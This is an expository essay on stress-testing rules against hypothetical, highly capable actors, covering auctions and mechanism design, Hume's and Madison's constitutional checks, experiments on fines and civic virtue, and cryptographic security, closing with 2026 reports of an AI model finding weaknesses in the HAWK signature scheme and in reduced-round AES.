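# Testing institutions and incentives against hypothetical actors far more capable than people

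## What the method is and the terms it uses

Testing an institution's rules against a hypothetical actor is a way to find their weak points before anyone exploits them. The designer imagines a participant with stated goals and powers, often far beyond any real person's, works out how that participant would behave under the rules, and checks whether the rules still serve their purpose. Constitution writers, cryptographers, economists and AI researchers have all used some version of this method, mostly without a shared name for it.

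The sale of a single item shows how the method works. Suppose several people want the same painting and each submits one sealed bid. Under the usual rule, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Someone who values the painting at 10 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 10, so they should bid less, but how much less depends on the other bids. If the best rival bid is going to be 6, the ideal bid is just above 6, and a bidder who guesses this gains almost 4. A bad guess can also send the painting to someone other than the bidder who values it most. In *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, the economist Hal Varian (1995) gives the example of two bidders who value an item at 1 and 2. The second wrongly believes that the first values it at a half, and bids slightly more than a half. If the first bids any higher, the item goes to the person who values it less.

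In his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, William Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder should still win but pay the second-highest bid. Someone who values the painting at 10 then does best to bid 10. Suppose they bid 8 instead. If the best rival bid is under 8, they win at the same price as before, and if it is over 10, they lose either way. If it is in between, at 9 for example, they lose a painting they could have had for 9. Bidding 12 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 10 and 12. If it is 11, the bidder wins but pays 11 for something worth 10 to them. The argument doesn't depend on how the rivals chose their bids, so it holds whether they are fools or infallible strategists.

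Economists call such a rule strategy-proof, meaning that truthful reporting is best for each participant whatever the others do. A small change to the rule can remove this property. Vickrey also considered charging the third-highest bid, and found that bidders then do well to bid somewhat above their value. How far above depends on the other bidders, so each bidder has to guess again about the rest.

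### The steps

The method has five steps.

1. State what the rules are for.
2. Give the actor goals and powers.
3. Find its best behaviour under the rules as they stand, including moves that nobody intended.
4. Compare the result with the purpose.
5. Change the rules, or write down the limit on the actor that they rely on.

The painting auction is meant to get the painting to whoever values it most. The actor is a self-interested bidder who can predict every rival's bid. The rule that winners pay their own bid fails the comparison in step four. The second-price rule passes as long as the bidders do not collude, a condition Vickrey stated.

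Security engineers follow a similar routine, called threat modeling. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces it to four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did the job well enough. Shostack + Associates' *The Four Question Framework* ties the first question to the organisation's goals, and notes that many things obscure or complicate them. The first question matters because an exploit is a course of action that the rules permit but that defeats their purpose. Unless that purpose is stated, nobody can tell an exploit from a clever but legitimate move.

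An Australian sale of satellite-television licences in 1993 shows what happens when a designer leaves moves out of step three. A company called Ucom won one licence with a bid of A$212 million and then defaulted. The licence passed to the second-highest bidder, which was also Ucom. It defaulted several more times and four months later paid A$117 million, A$95 million less than its first bid. Varian, who tells the story, says this delayed Australian pay television by a year or more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite TV Bid Thrown Out* (1993), Ucom and another newcomer had each paid only a $341 submission fee, and the government responded by demanding a 5% deposit from later bidders. Ucom's strategy took no unusual intelligence, and an official who had imagined a bidder free to bid many times and default for almost nothing would have found it before the sale.

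### Which powers to exaggerate

The capability gap is the difference in knowledge, computing power, strategic skill, speed or resources between the actor under test and the people who write or enforce the rules. A designer can widen the gap in one of these respects without changing the others. Motive is separate from capability. David Hume advised treating everyone in government as a knave, which changes the motives officials are assumed to have but not their abilities. An actor may also be able to do things that no single person can, such as copy itself or coordinate perfectly with others.

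The result depends on which of these advantages the designer picks. In the second-price auction, 10 is still the best bid even for a bidder who knows every rival's valuation and has unlimited computing power and perfect strategic skill. Wealth doesn't help either, since a bigger budget only lets the bidder overpay. Speed helps somebody who can put in a bid after seeing the others. Vickrey worried that a "shill" for the seller could do this, bidding just under the top bid to push up the price. He suggested that a trustworthy holder collect all the bids and deliver them together.

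Motive does break the result, because Vickrey's argument assumes that bidders care only about their own gain. Suppose the bidder who values the painting at 10 has a grudge against the one serious rival and good reason to expect that rival to bid 20. Bidding 19 then costs the bidder nothing and makes the rival pay 19 instead of 10. Coordination also breaks the result, because if the runner-up agrees to stay out, the winner pays only the third-highest bid.

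Game theorists have separate terms for these last two. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Halpern's *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) calls an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by deviating together, and *t*-immune if up to *t* deviating players cannot hurt the rest, whatever their reasons. A set of strategies with both properties is (*k*, *t*)-robust, and a Nash equilibrium is only (1, 0)-robust. Halpern's example is a group at a bargaining table where everyone who stays gets the highest possible payoff. No coalition gains by leaving, but one person who leaves for private reasons can harm everyone who remains. A designer who tested only for profitable deviations, even by coalitions, would miss this weakness.

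Copying is the least familiar of the powers, and the rules have to define what counts as a participant before questions of strategy arise. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulates sixteen software planners, sixteen exact copies of them, and sixty-four paid route-planning tasks competing for four computing slots. The same scenario ran under three sets of rules. In the first, each copy was a new supplier that owned its skill and collected its own pay. In the second, the copy was extra capacity that the original owner licensed out, not a new participant. In the third, the copy was a successor that shared some of the original's duties but inherited none of its money. The planners did exactly the same work in all three runs, but the number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40 respectively, and the duties and pay went to different parties. Every task succeeded, so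 the simulation doesn't show which arrangement would survive an actor that copied itself for advantage. It does show that "one bid each" or "one vote each" has no fixed meaning for such an actor until someone defines whether a copy counts as a separate participant.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that AI agents can make the same systematic errors, which weakens any rule that relies on independent judgements. It treats principles from human institutions as hypotheses to test on such agents.

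### Mechanism design

The method draws on mechanism design, a body of theory from economics, and on theory from computer security. A mechanism, as Leonid Hurwicz defined it in 1960, is a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Auctions and voting rules are examples. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each participant does best by reporting truthfully, or by acting as the designer intends. In the strong form, called strategy-proofness, this holds whatever the others do, while in the weaker form it may hold only if the others also report truthfully or act as intended.

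The central tool is the revelation principle. Whatever a mechanism can achieve, an incentive-compatible one can also achieve by asking participants what they privately know. A participant's best move under any rules depends on what that participant knows, so the designer can write new rules that make the move for participants once they report it. Suppose two bidders compete for a painting in an auction where the winner pays their own bid, and each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20. Vickrey showed that with *N* such bidders, each should bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value, which is half when there are two. The seller could instead ask for values and have a clerk enter half of each as the bid. A bidder who values the painting at 10 would report 10 and the clerk would bid 5, giving the same outcome as the original auction. Lying to the clerk would have the same effect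 as choosing a worse bid in that auction.

The revelation principle lets a designer prove things about all rules by examining only the truthful ones. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), written for the award to Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, uses the sale of a piano as an example. Erika owns it, Peter might buy it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Ideally they trade whenever Peter values it more, but Erika has reason to overstate her value and Peter to understate his. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no incentive-compatible direct mechanism that both would join voluntarily produces every worthwhile trade. By the revelation principle, no other mechanism does either. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible rule produces a sale only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's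 by at least a quarter. Vickrey had already described a public agency that could get honest reports from both buyers and sellers, and found that it would have to pay out more than it took in.

Much of this theory concerns delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who may know more than the principal or want something else. Vickrey saw this problem in his own second-price auction, which addresses the bidders' incentives but not those of the official who runs the sale. When the seller is a government or a large company, that official may not act in its interests. The official and the top bidder could show the runner-up the top bid and offer a bribe, so that the sale settles at the third-highest price. Vickrey conceded that this would be a serious disadvantage of the second-price method if nobody could prevent it.

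In *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans answers the long-standing complaint that economists' models assume people who calculate perfectly. He argues that the complaint fails when the subject is a superintelligent agent, and that theorists have in effect studied such agents for over a century. Varian made a similar suggestion about software in 1995. This is a fair defence of the method, but it covers only the most capable agents. In *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) put four language models into second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. All four bid too low, by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 27B. When the price instead rose step by step and the models only had to decide whether to stay or quit, Gemma's average error fell to $0.30. Prompting the models to consider what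 rivals expected of them made their bids worse, under a rule where thinking about rivals is useless. The researchers deliberately chose older models because they expected the strongest ones to master such auctions, so these figures don't describe today's frontier models. They do show that a rule that is safe against a perfect strategist can still misallocate the item when the bidders are mediocre strategists.

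### Adversarial analysis

In computer security, the participant under test is usually an adversary, someone who wants the system to fail or wants what it protects. The analyst begins with a threat model, which states explicitly what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Vickrey did not use the term, but his auction has a threat model in which bidders want their own profit, may know anything about one another's values, and cannot collude. It does not cover bribed officials or bidders who hold a grudge.

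A bounded adversary has limited computing power, knowledge or resources, and a guarantee against it holds only as long as the limit does. An unbounded adversary has no assumed limit on computing power, so the guarantee must depend on something else. In the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, it depends on the adversary not knowing the key. "Unbounded" refers only to computing power, so this adversary still cannot physically steal the key. The omnipotence test in AI safety removes the other limits too, using a hypothetical system that suddenly knows everything and can do anything.

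### Proof, search and prediction

Designers have three ways to find out what the actor would do, and the results deserve different amounts of trust.

A proof covers every strategy in the model. The argument for bidding 10 is a proof, so a more intelligent rival cannot overturn it. Its weakness is that it covers only what the model includes, so a proof about bids does not cover defaults if the model leaves them out. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the perfectly rational agent of economics as a "mythical agent" confined to a "small world", a narrow domain of known options and probabilities.

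The tester searches for a strategy that defeats the rules, trying one after another by hand or by machine. A single success proves that the rules can be defeated, because anyone can replay it. Varian describes a selling program that is given its owner's lowest acceptable price and accepts any offer above it. A buyer who starts at zero and raises the offer in small steps will get the item for barely more than that minimum. A failed search proves the rules safe only if it covered every possible strategy. Otherwise, the tester may have tried too few moves or the wrong kind. This problem is worse here than in ordinary testing, because the actor is by definition more capable than the people it is tested against and is most likely to find the strategies they overlook.

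The remaining method is informal prediction, in which someone reasons in words about what the actor would do. Gans predicts that superintelligent agents would hold one another in check because control requires physical resources, their preferences would differ, and even their abilities have limits. He grants that this falls short of a real assurance. Such predictions can suggest what to prove or where to search, but making them requires a person to reason like an actor that reasons better than people do. They are hardest to check when the actor's reasoning is opaque, meaning that the people judging its result cannot follow or check the reasoning step by step.

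## Constitutions designed for self-interested officials

Constitution writers tested rules against an imagined villain long before economists developed the theory of mechanism design. In *Essays Moral, Political and Literary* (1741), David Hume endorsed a maxim he credited to earlier political writers. It held that whoever designs a government and its checks should assume every man is "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. The designer then looks for rules that lead even this person to serve the public. Hume wrote that without such rules, people have no real security for their liberty and property, because both depend on their rulers' good will.

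Hume did not believe that most people are knaves. He admitted that it seems strange for a maxim to be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and explained that people are more honest in private life than in public life, and will go to greater lengths to serve a party than to serve themselves. *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) restates this in terms of reputation. A merchant who cheats a customer bears all the disgrace, because the customer knows who did it. A politician who cheats on behalf of a party of a hundred members bears only about a hundredth of it. Honour therefore restrains the merchant far more than the politician, even if their characters are identical. So the maxim is partly a factual claim about groups, and Hume thought that a senate could behave as if none of its members cared about the public.

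Hume's main example was the British constitution of his day, which divided power among the Crown, the Lords and the Commons. He thought that the Commons could take all the power whenever it pleased, but that the selfishness of its members prevented this. The Commons as a body would gain by taking over, but an individual member could gain more by voting with the Crown in return for a reward. Hume concluded that some corruption was necessary to preserve the constitution. This conclusion is uncomfortable because a designer would normally try to stop members from selling their votes. The safeguard also works only while the members fail to act together.

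### Madison's checks

Alexander Hamilton borrowed Hume's maxim, and James Madison used the same reasoning in *The Federalist 51* (1788) to defend the proposed US constitution. Madison regarded elections as the main control on government, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions".

Madison wanted each department of government to have a will of its own. The members of one department should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not control their pay. He allowed an exception for the appointment of judges, because the job requires unusual qualifications and because judges with permanent tenure soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also wanted officials in each department to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other departments. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition,"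 he wrote. For example, a president who cares only about personal power has a selfish reason to veto a bill that would take some of it away, and doing so also protects the separation of powers.

Madison argued that the legislature is the strongest department in a republic, so he proposed to split it into two houses, with different methods of election and as little connection as possible. He also wanted to strengthen the executive, but saw two faults in the obvious means, an absolute veto. An executive might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it treacherously on extraordinary ones. He suggested that a link between the executive and the weaker house might work better, since that house could then support the executive without abandoning its own rights.

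Madison applied the same reasoning to voters. A majority with a common interest can oppress everyone else. A ruler independent of the people could protect the minority, but might just as well side with the majority or turn against both. He preferred a large republic with so many interests and sects that an unjust majority would be hard to form. He also counted on state and federal governments to control one another. As with Hume's House of Commons, much of the protection comes from how hard it is for selfish people to combine.

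### Why the average official is a bad guide

A veto that stops bad laws can also stop good ones, and if most officials are decent, it may stop more good laws than bad. In 1985 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended designing constitutions as if officials were knaves, using an argument that does not require most officials to be knaves.

They compared a constitution to a building contract. Someone hiring a builder checks the builder's reputation first and won't sign with a likely crook. But the lawyer who drafts the contract still writes it as if the builder were a crook, even when the builder is unlikely to be one, because the contract exists to cover that case.

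Their more important argument is that harm grows faster than misconduct. Suppose an official's harm is the square of their misconduct, measured from 0 to 10. If one official is at 0 and another is at 10, they do harm of 0 and 100, an average of 50. Their average misconduct is 5, but an official at 5 would do harm of only 25. A designer who studies the typical official will therefore underestimate the average harm by half.

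Brennan and Buchanan found the same pattern in monopolies. In their example, half of the monopolists charge the most profitable price and half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the loss to society grows with the square of the gap between actual and ideal output. Modeling a single monopolist who charges the average of the two prices again underestimates the average loss by half.

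The error can change which rules a designer adopts. Suppose a new rule prevents any misconduct above 4 but also restricts good officials. The table gives the harm per official under three assumptions, not counting the loss from restricting good officials.

| Officials assumed | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 5, the average | 25 | 16 | 9 |
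| One at 0 and one at 10, the true mix | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Both at 10, the knave | 100 | 16 | 84 |

If the lost flexibility does 20 units of harm per official, the rule is worth having, and the designer who models the average official wrongly rejects it. If it does 60, the rule does more harm than good, and the designer who models everyone as a knave wrongly adopts it. An official who would do the true average harm of 50 is at about 7.1, the square root of 50. So the argument supports a model more cynical than the average, but not one that supposes *every* man a knave. Brennan and Buchanan accepted this, and claimed only that the right model is closer to the worst case than the evidence about typical behaviour suggests.

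The argument also depends on harm rising faster than misconduct. If harm rose in proportion to misconduct, constitutional designers could correctly estimate it from the average official's conduct. Brennan and Buchanan took their curve from the economics of supply and demand, and it is less obvious what curve fits a corrupt judge or a stolen election. Accelerating harm does seem plausible where misconduct can destroy the means of correcting it, as when an official cancels the next election.

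A different objection concerns the people who write and enforce the rules. Buchanan once asked the economist Richard Musgrave whether he would muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody. By Buchanan's account, Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Farrant and Paganelli think Buchanan's position is also too hopeful. A muzzle works whatever the tiger wants, but a constitutional rule works only if people enforce it, and those people are assumed to be knaves. Farrant and Paganelli quote the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that whatever enforces the rules is itself unbounded.

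Farrant and Paganelli argue that Hume avoids this problem because no single person wrote the British constitution. It grew out of centuries of bargaining between selfish parties, who checked one another while the rules were forming. That may explain why an old constitution survives, but it is little help to someone writing a new one. Madison's answer is more useful to a designer because he tries to give each enforcer a selfish reason to enforce the rules. He still assumes that when one branch breaks the rules, enough people in the others will find it in their interest to resist.

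### Whether rules for knaves produce knaves

So far, this section has treated officials' characters as unaffected by the rules. The economist Bruno Frey objected in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that distrustful laws can destroy the good will on which a state depends. He agreed that a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but thought it should also convey trust in citizens and politicians.

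In *Trusting Constitutions*, Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) raise this objection to the argument from accelerating harm and describe two ways a rule could weaken people's motivation. People who feel controlled by a rule may stop supplying their own motive, since the rule already supplies one. They may also lose self-esteem, and with it their motivation, when a rule implies that nobody has noticed their good intentions. A rule that people experience as supportive can instead strengthen their motivation.

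Crowding out matters less when the rule is harder to break. In the example above, suppose the rule offends the good official so much that they also move to 4. Average harm rises from 8 to 16, still far below the original 50. Crowding out cannot overturn the case for a limit that nobody can break, although it can make a limit with other drawbacks not worth having. It is more dangerous where enforcement is patchy and the state relies on people to behave well unobserved, as it does when they declare their income for tax.

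Frey and his colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of tax evasion in Switzerland's 26 cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978, allowing for differences in tax rates, fines, audits and income. In the cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. In the cantons that relied most on elected representatives, the share was four points above the average. Neither the size of the fine nor the chance of an audit had a statistically significant effect.

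This evidence supports the objection less than it seems to. Cantons did not receive their institutions at random, so a tradition of civic trust could have produced both the referendums and the honest tax returns. More importantly, a referendum lets citizens overrule their politicians, so it is a check on officials as well as a sign of trust in voters. The Swiss figures are therefore consistent with a constitution that trusts citizens and treats politicians as knaves.

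### The day-care fines

The best-known experiment on this question, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), tracked how often parents were late to pick up their children at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents were late a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, for delays of ten minutes or more, at six randomly chosen centres. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. They removed the fine at the start of week 17.

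The six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each before the fine, just over 16 while it was in force, and almost 19 in the four weeks after its removal. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell from 10 in the first four weeks to about 8 in the last four.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations for this result and said they could not rule out either, though many people treat it as proof that penalties drive out virtue. In one explanation, the fine changed a social norm, so that parents stopped seeing the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse and began to see it as a service they could buy.

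The other explanation assumes that every parent is perfectly rational and selfish. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not tell how the centre would respond if they were often late. A strict owner might expel the child. When the owner announced a small fine instead, parents concluded that nothing worse would happen, and the delay was worth more to them than the fine. Removing the fine did not make the owner seem any stricter, so parents kept coming late. On this account, the experiment is no evidence against designing rules for knaves. The fine was a bad rule for knaves, and a designer who had considered what selfish parents would learn from it could have predicted that it would fail.

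Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the details. Online survey respondents who read a description of the day-care situation said that a fine would make them late less often. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers in Israel ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Those drivers already knew that running a red light was a punishable offence, so they had less to learn about the rules from a higher fine than the parents in Haifa did from a new one.

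Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, came closer to separating the motives. They paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who failed to do it left a partner with extra work. Some people faced no fine for failing, some a low fine and some a fine proportional to the extra work. The fines went to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but fines made selfish people more reliable and public-spirited people less reliable. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, public-spirited people became more reliable, apparently because they could no longer think of it as payment for the partner's trouble.

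Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, also found that selfish behaviour carries less stigma when the punisher may profit from the punishment. In Haifa the fines went to the centre's owner. These results partly support Frey, since some penalties do weaken good motives. They also suggest that a designer can keep penalties and avoid much of the damage by choosing who collects the fine. None of these experiments involved people in public office, who have more to gain from misconduct than a parent who is running late.

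### How much demoralisation would be too much

Strict rules may be worth having even if they weaken virtue. In *Trusting individuals versus trusting institutions*, Robert Goodin (2000) grants that Hume is right if good people stay good under such rules, since enforcement can then only increase the number of contracts people keep. He then uses a simplified model to ask how much the rules would have to weaken virtue before people did better by relying on one another's word.

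The result of such a calculation depends on how often the courts succeed and how many honest people they demoralise. For illustration, suppose that 80 people in 100 keep their contracts out of honour, and the other 20 do so only if somebody makes them. Courts that succeed with half of the 20 raise the number of contracts kept from 80 to 90. Suppose the courts' existence also demoralises some of the honest people, who then keep their contracts only when made to, which is half the time. Demoralising 20 of them, a quarter of all the honest people, would cancel the gain. If the courts succeed only one time in ten, they add just 2 contracts, and demoralising 3 honest people is enough to leave fewer contracts kept than before. If they succeed nine times in ten, more contracts would be kept than before even if all 80 were demoralised.

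So the worst policy may be a penalty that insults honest people and barely inconveniences the rest. The Haifa fine may have been such a penalty, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

Brian Kogelmann rejects more of Frey's argument in a 2023 *Public Choice* article. Econlib's *An Amendment to David Hume* recommends the article as a defence of "knavish constitutions". Kogelmann argues that politics makes people knaves under any constitution, and that constitutions with strict constraints cultivate virtue better than those without them. His first claim fits Hume's observation about parties. If it is right, Frey is comparing strict constitutions with an imaginary alternative in which politicians keep their good character. The second claim, about how institutions shape politicians, is harder to judge from the evidence above, because the experiments followed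 parents and laboratory subjects for weeks or less.

### Precautions with risks of their own

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule raises a different objection in *Precautionary Constitutionalism* (2014), where he compares Hume's maxim to the principle that a new drug should stay off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. A pamphleteer who opposed the US constitution under the name Brutus took this attitude to an extreme, proposing as an axiom that the people should never give their rulers a power that would injure the people if used. The axiom doesn't account for how likely the injury is, or what the country loses if its government lacks that power.

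Vermeule takes the case for precautions seriously. A successful dictator may abolish the courts and elections that could have removed him, so it can be too late to act once the danger is visible. Such disasters may also be more likely than their absence in recent history suggests. But he considers it a mistake to take precautions systematically, because they carry risks too. Requiring juries to acquit if they have a reasonable doubt protects innocent defendants, but some of the guilty people this frees may harm other innocent people. A court that can strike down laws may protect rights that a legislature would violate, but it may also block good laws by reading rights too broadly.

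People with the same fear sometimes support opposite rules. At the convention that drafted the US constitution, Edmund Randolph opposed having a single president, whom he called the "foetus of monarchy". James Wilson replied that a single president would be the best safeguard against tyranny. Both men were guarding against the worst case, but that could not settle which of them was right.

Vermeule argues that designers should weigh the risks on both sides and choose the best precautions instead of taking as many as possible. This is compatible with Brennan and Buchanan's argument from accelerating harm, which is also based on expected losses. But Vermeule's view counts against going further and treating every official as a knave, however large the losses from that rule. The designer in the table does this and accepts a loss of 60 for a benefit of 42.

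Weighing depends on the judgement of the officials who do it, a weakness Hume would have recognised. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court weighed the gravity of the danger, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of free speech, and upheld the convictions of Communists who advocated overthrowing the government. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it adopted a much firmer rule, under which a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A firm rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it leaves less to the judgement of officials who may be frightened or self-interested. The case for weighing is strongest when officials have no stake in the result, which a constitution cannot assume.

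### A knave of ordinary ability

Hume's maxim exaggerates only people's motives, so his knave is no cleverer than the people around him and has trouble trusting other knaves. The safeguards rely on these limits. If the members of Hume's House of Commons could make binding agreements, they could accept the Crown's rewards and still vote together to take its power. Madison's two houses would offer little protection if one actor controlled both. Testing a constitution only against worse motives will not reveal these failures.

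Differences in power can cause trouble even among ordinary people. Econlib's article suggests that Hume may have underestimated the threat from a chief executive, especially now that states are so powerful. Madison said that the means of defence must match the danger of attack, and his remedy for an overly strong legislature was to divide it and strengthen its rival. To apply that remedy, the designer must know which branch is too strong and be able to divide its power. An official far better than others at planning and persuading would keep that advantage in any office, and rival officials might not recognise an encroachment in time to resist it.

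## Ciphers designed against an adversary with unlimited computing power

Hume exaggerated only an adversary's motives, but cryptographers also exaggerate its abilities, sometimes assuming it has unlimited computing power. A few of their guarantees hold even against such an adversary, but most hold only as long as nobody is fast or clever enough to break them. In 2026, AI systems tested several of these weaker guarantees.

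### The enemy knows the system

In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system should still work after the enemy has captured it, as long as the key stays secret. The key is a piece of information that determines how the system scrambles a message, and its users can change it whenever they like. The mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), writing that "the enemy knows the system". He thought this was pessimistic but realistic in the long run, since somebody will eventually find out how the system works.

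The principle is mainly about what is easy to replace. If an army's system leaks, the army must retrain the thousands of people who use it, but it can replace a leaked key in minutes. The principle also settles most of the threat model in advance, because the designer assumes the adversary has everything except the key.

### A cipher that computing power cannot break

Shannon asked how secure a cipher would be against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and the one-time pad is perfectly secure against such an enemy.

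Suppose a general wants to send one of four orders, written as 00 for hold, 01 for advance, 10 for retreat and 11 for surrender. The general and a field commander have already tossed a coin twice and each kept a copy of the result, which is the key. To encrypt an order, the general compares it with the key digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the order is 10 and the key is 11, the scrambled message, or ciphertext, is 01. The commander compares 01 with the key in the same way and gets 10 back.

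An enemy who intercepts 01 and knows the system can try every key.

| Key tried | Result | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | Advance |
| 01 | 00 | Hold |
| 10 | 11 | Surrender |
| 11 | 10 | Retreat |

Each order appears exactly once, and the coin made all four keys equally likely. A faster computer would only produce the same table sooner.

Suppose the state of the battle had already led the enemy to expect a retreat with 70% probability and each of the other three orders with 10%. Whatever the order was, the ciphertext had a one in four chance of being 01. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a retreat after the interception is (0.7 × 0.25) / 0.25, which is still 70%. A cipher has what Shannon called perfect secrecy if intercepting any ciphertext leaves the probability of every message unchanged.

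### What perfect secrecy costs

Suppose the general saves effort by tossing the coin once and using the result for both digits, so that the key is either 00 or 11. The ciphertext 01 can now mean only advance or retreat, and the probability of a retreat rises to 87.5%. Shannon proved that any cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as messages. For every message to remain possible, each one needs a key that turns the ciphertext into it, and a single key turns the ciphertext into only one message. Perfect secrecy for a one-gigabyte file therefore takes a gigabyte of random key, and the sender has to deliver that key by some other secure route.

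The users must also throw the key away after one use. If the general uses 11 again to send 00, the second ciphertext is 11, which differs from the first ciphertext in the first digit and matches it in the second. Because both orders were encrypted with the same key, the enemy knows that the orders also differ in the first digit and match in the second. Worse, once the enemy sees the army retreat, it can work out the key from the first ciphertext and read the second order.

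### Keys too long to guess

Most people use ciphers with short keys instead. If someone encrypts a page of English with a 128-bit key, almost certainly only that key will turn the ciphertext back into readable text. An adversary with unlimited computing power could try every key and read the page. The cipher is safe only against adversaries with limited computing power, a property cryptographers call computational security.

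The bound can be very generous. There are 2^128 possible 128-bit keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An adversary trying 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. At the same rate, trying every 64-bit key would take about 18 seconds. Each additional bit doubles the adversary's work and adds very little to the user's, so another 20 bits would offset a millionfold increase in computer speed.

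This arithmetic accounts for the adversary's speed but assumes that it has no better method than guessing. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, the cryptographer Bas Westerbaan (2023) answered a question about future AI by describing cryptography as designed "with the hope" that breaking it takes a minimum amount of computation. He pointed out that cryptographers have misjudged that amount before because they didn't know of some trick. He added that a much faster method may not exist, in which case even a future AI could not find one. Both points are right, but nobody knows which ciphers each applies to.

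### Proofs that rest on a hard problem

Cryptographers reduce this uncertainty by tying many ciphers to a few well-studied problems, such as factoring. The RSA cipher, from 1977, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the messages. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that finding the primes is very hard, but checking them takes a single division.

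A proof by reduction shows that anyone who could break a cipher could also solve the mathematical problem it is based on. Michael Rabin's variant of RSA has such a proof. It encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by the public number, so decrypting means finding a square root in this arithmetic. Suppose the public number is 77 and somebody has a machine that finds these roots. The owner picks 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the machine the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine receives only the remainder, which is the same for all four, so half the time it will return 32 or 45. If it returns 32, the difference from 10 is 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the two secret primes that multiply to 77. If it returns 45, the same calculation gives 7, the other prime.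 Otherwise the owner tries again with a new number. The method works for public numbers of any size, so a machine that breaks Rabin's cipher can also be used to factor the public number.

The mathematician John D. Cook notes that nobody has proved that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. Factoring is enough to break RSA, but there may be an easier way. Even a proof of this kind, called a reduction, does not show that factoring is hard. Proving that a method solves a problem within a given time is much easier than proving that no method could do it faster. A cleverer adversary could therefore find a fast way to factor and break every cipher that relies on the difficulty of factoring, even though the reduction would still be valid.

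### What AI systems did to these beliefs in 2026

Such a belief failed most clearly with HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let people check who approved a file. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

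The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. For the smallest key size, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the original security, but would also have removed much of the scheme's appeal. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it.

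Anthropic's work on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, is reassuring by comparison. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how large its security margin is. The model made the best known attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still assumes an adversary who can get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted, and it doesn't work on all ten rounds.

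The model's work shows that a failed search may reflect a lack of effort rather than a secure cipher. At first it found nothing and reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. After a researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas, it found one within days.

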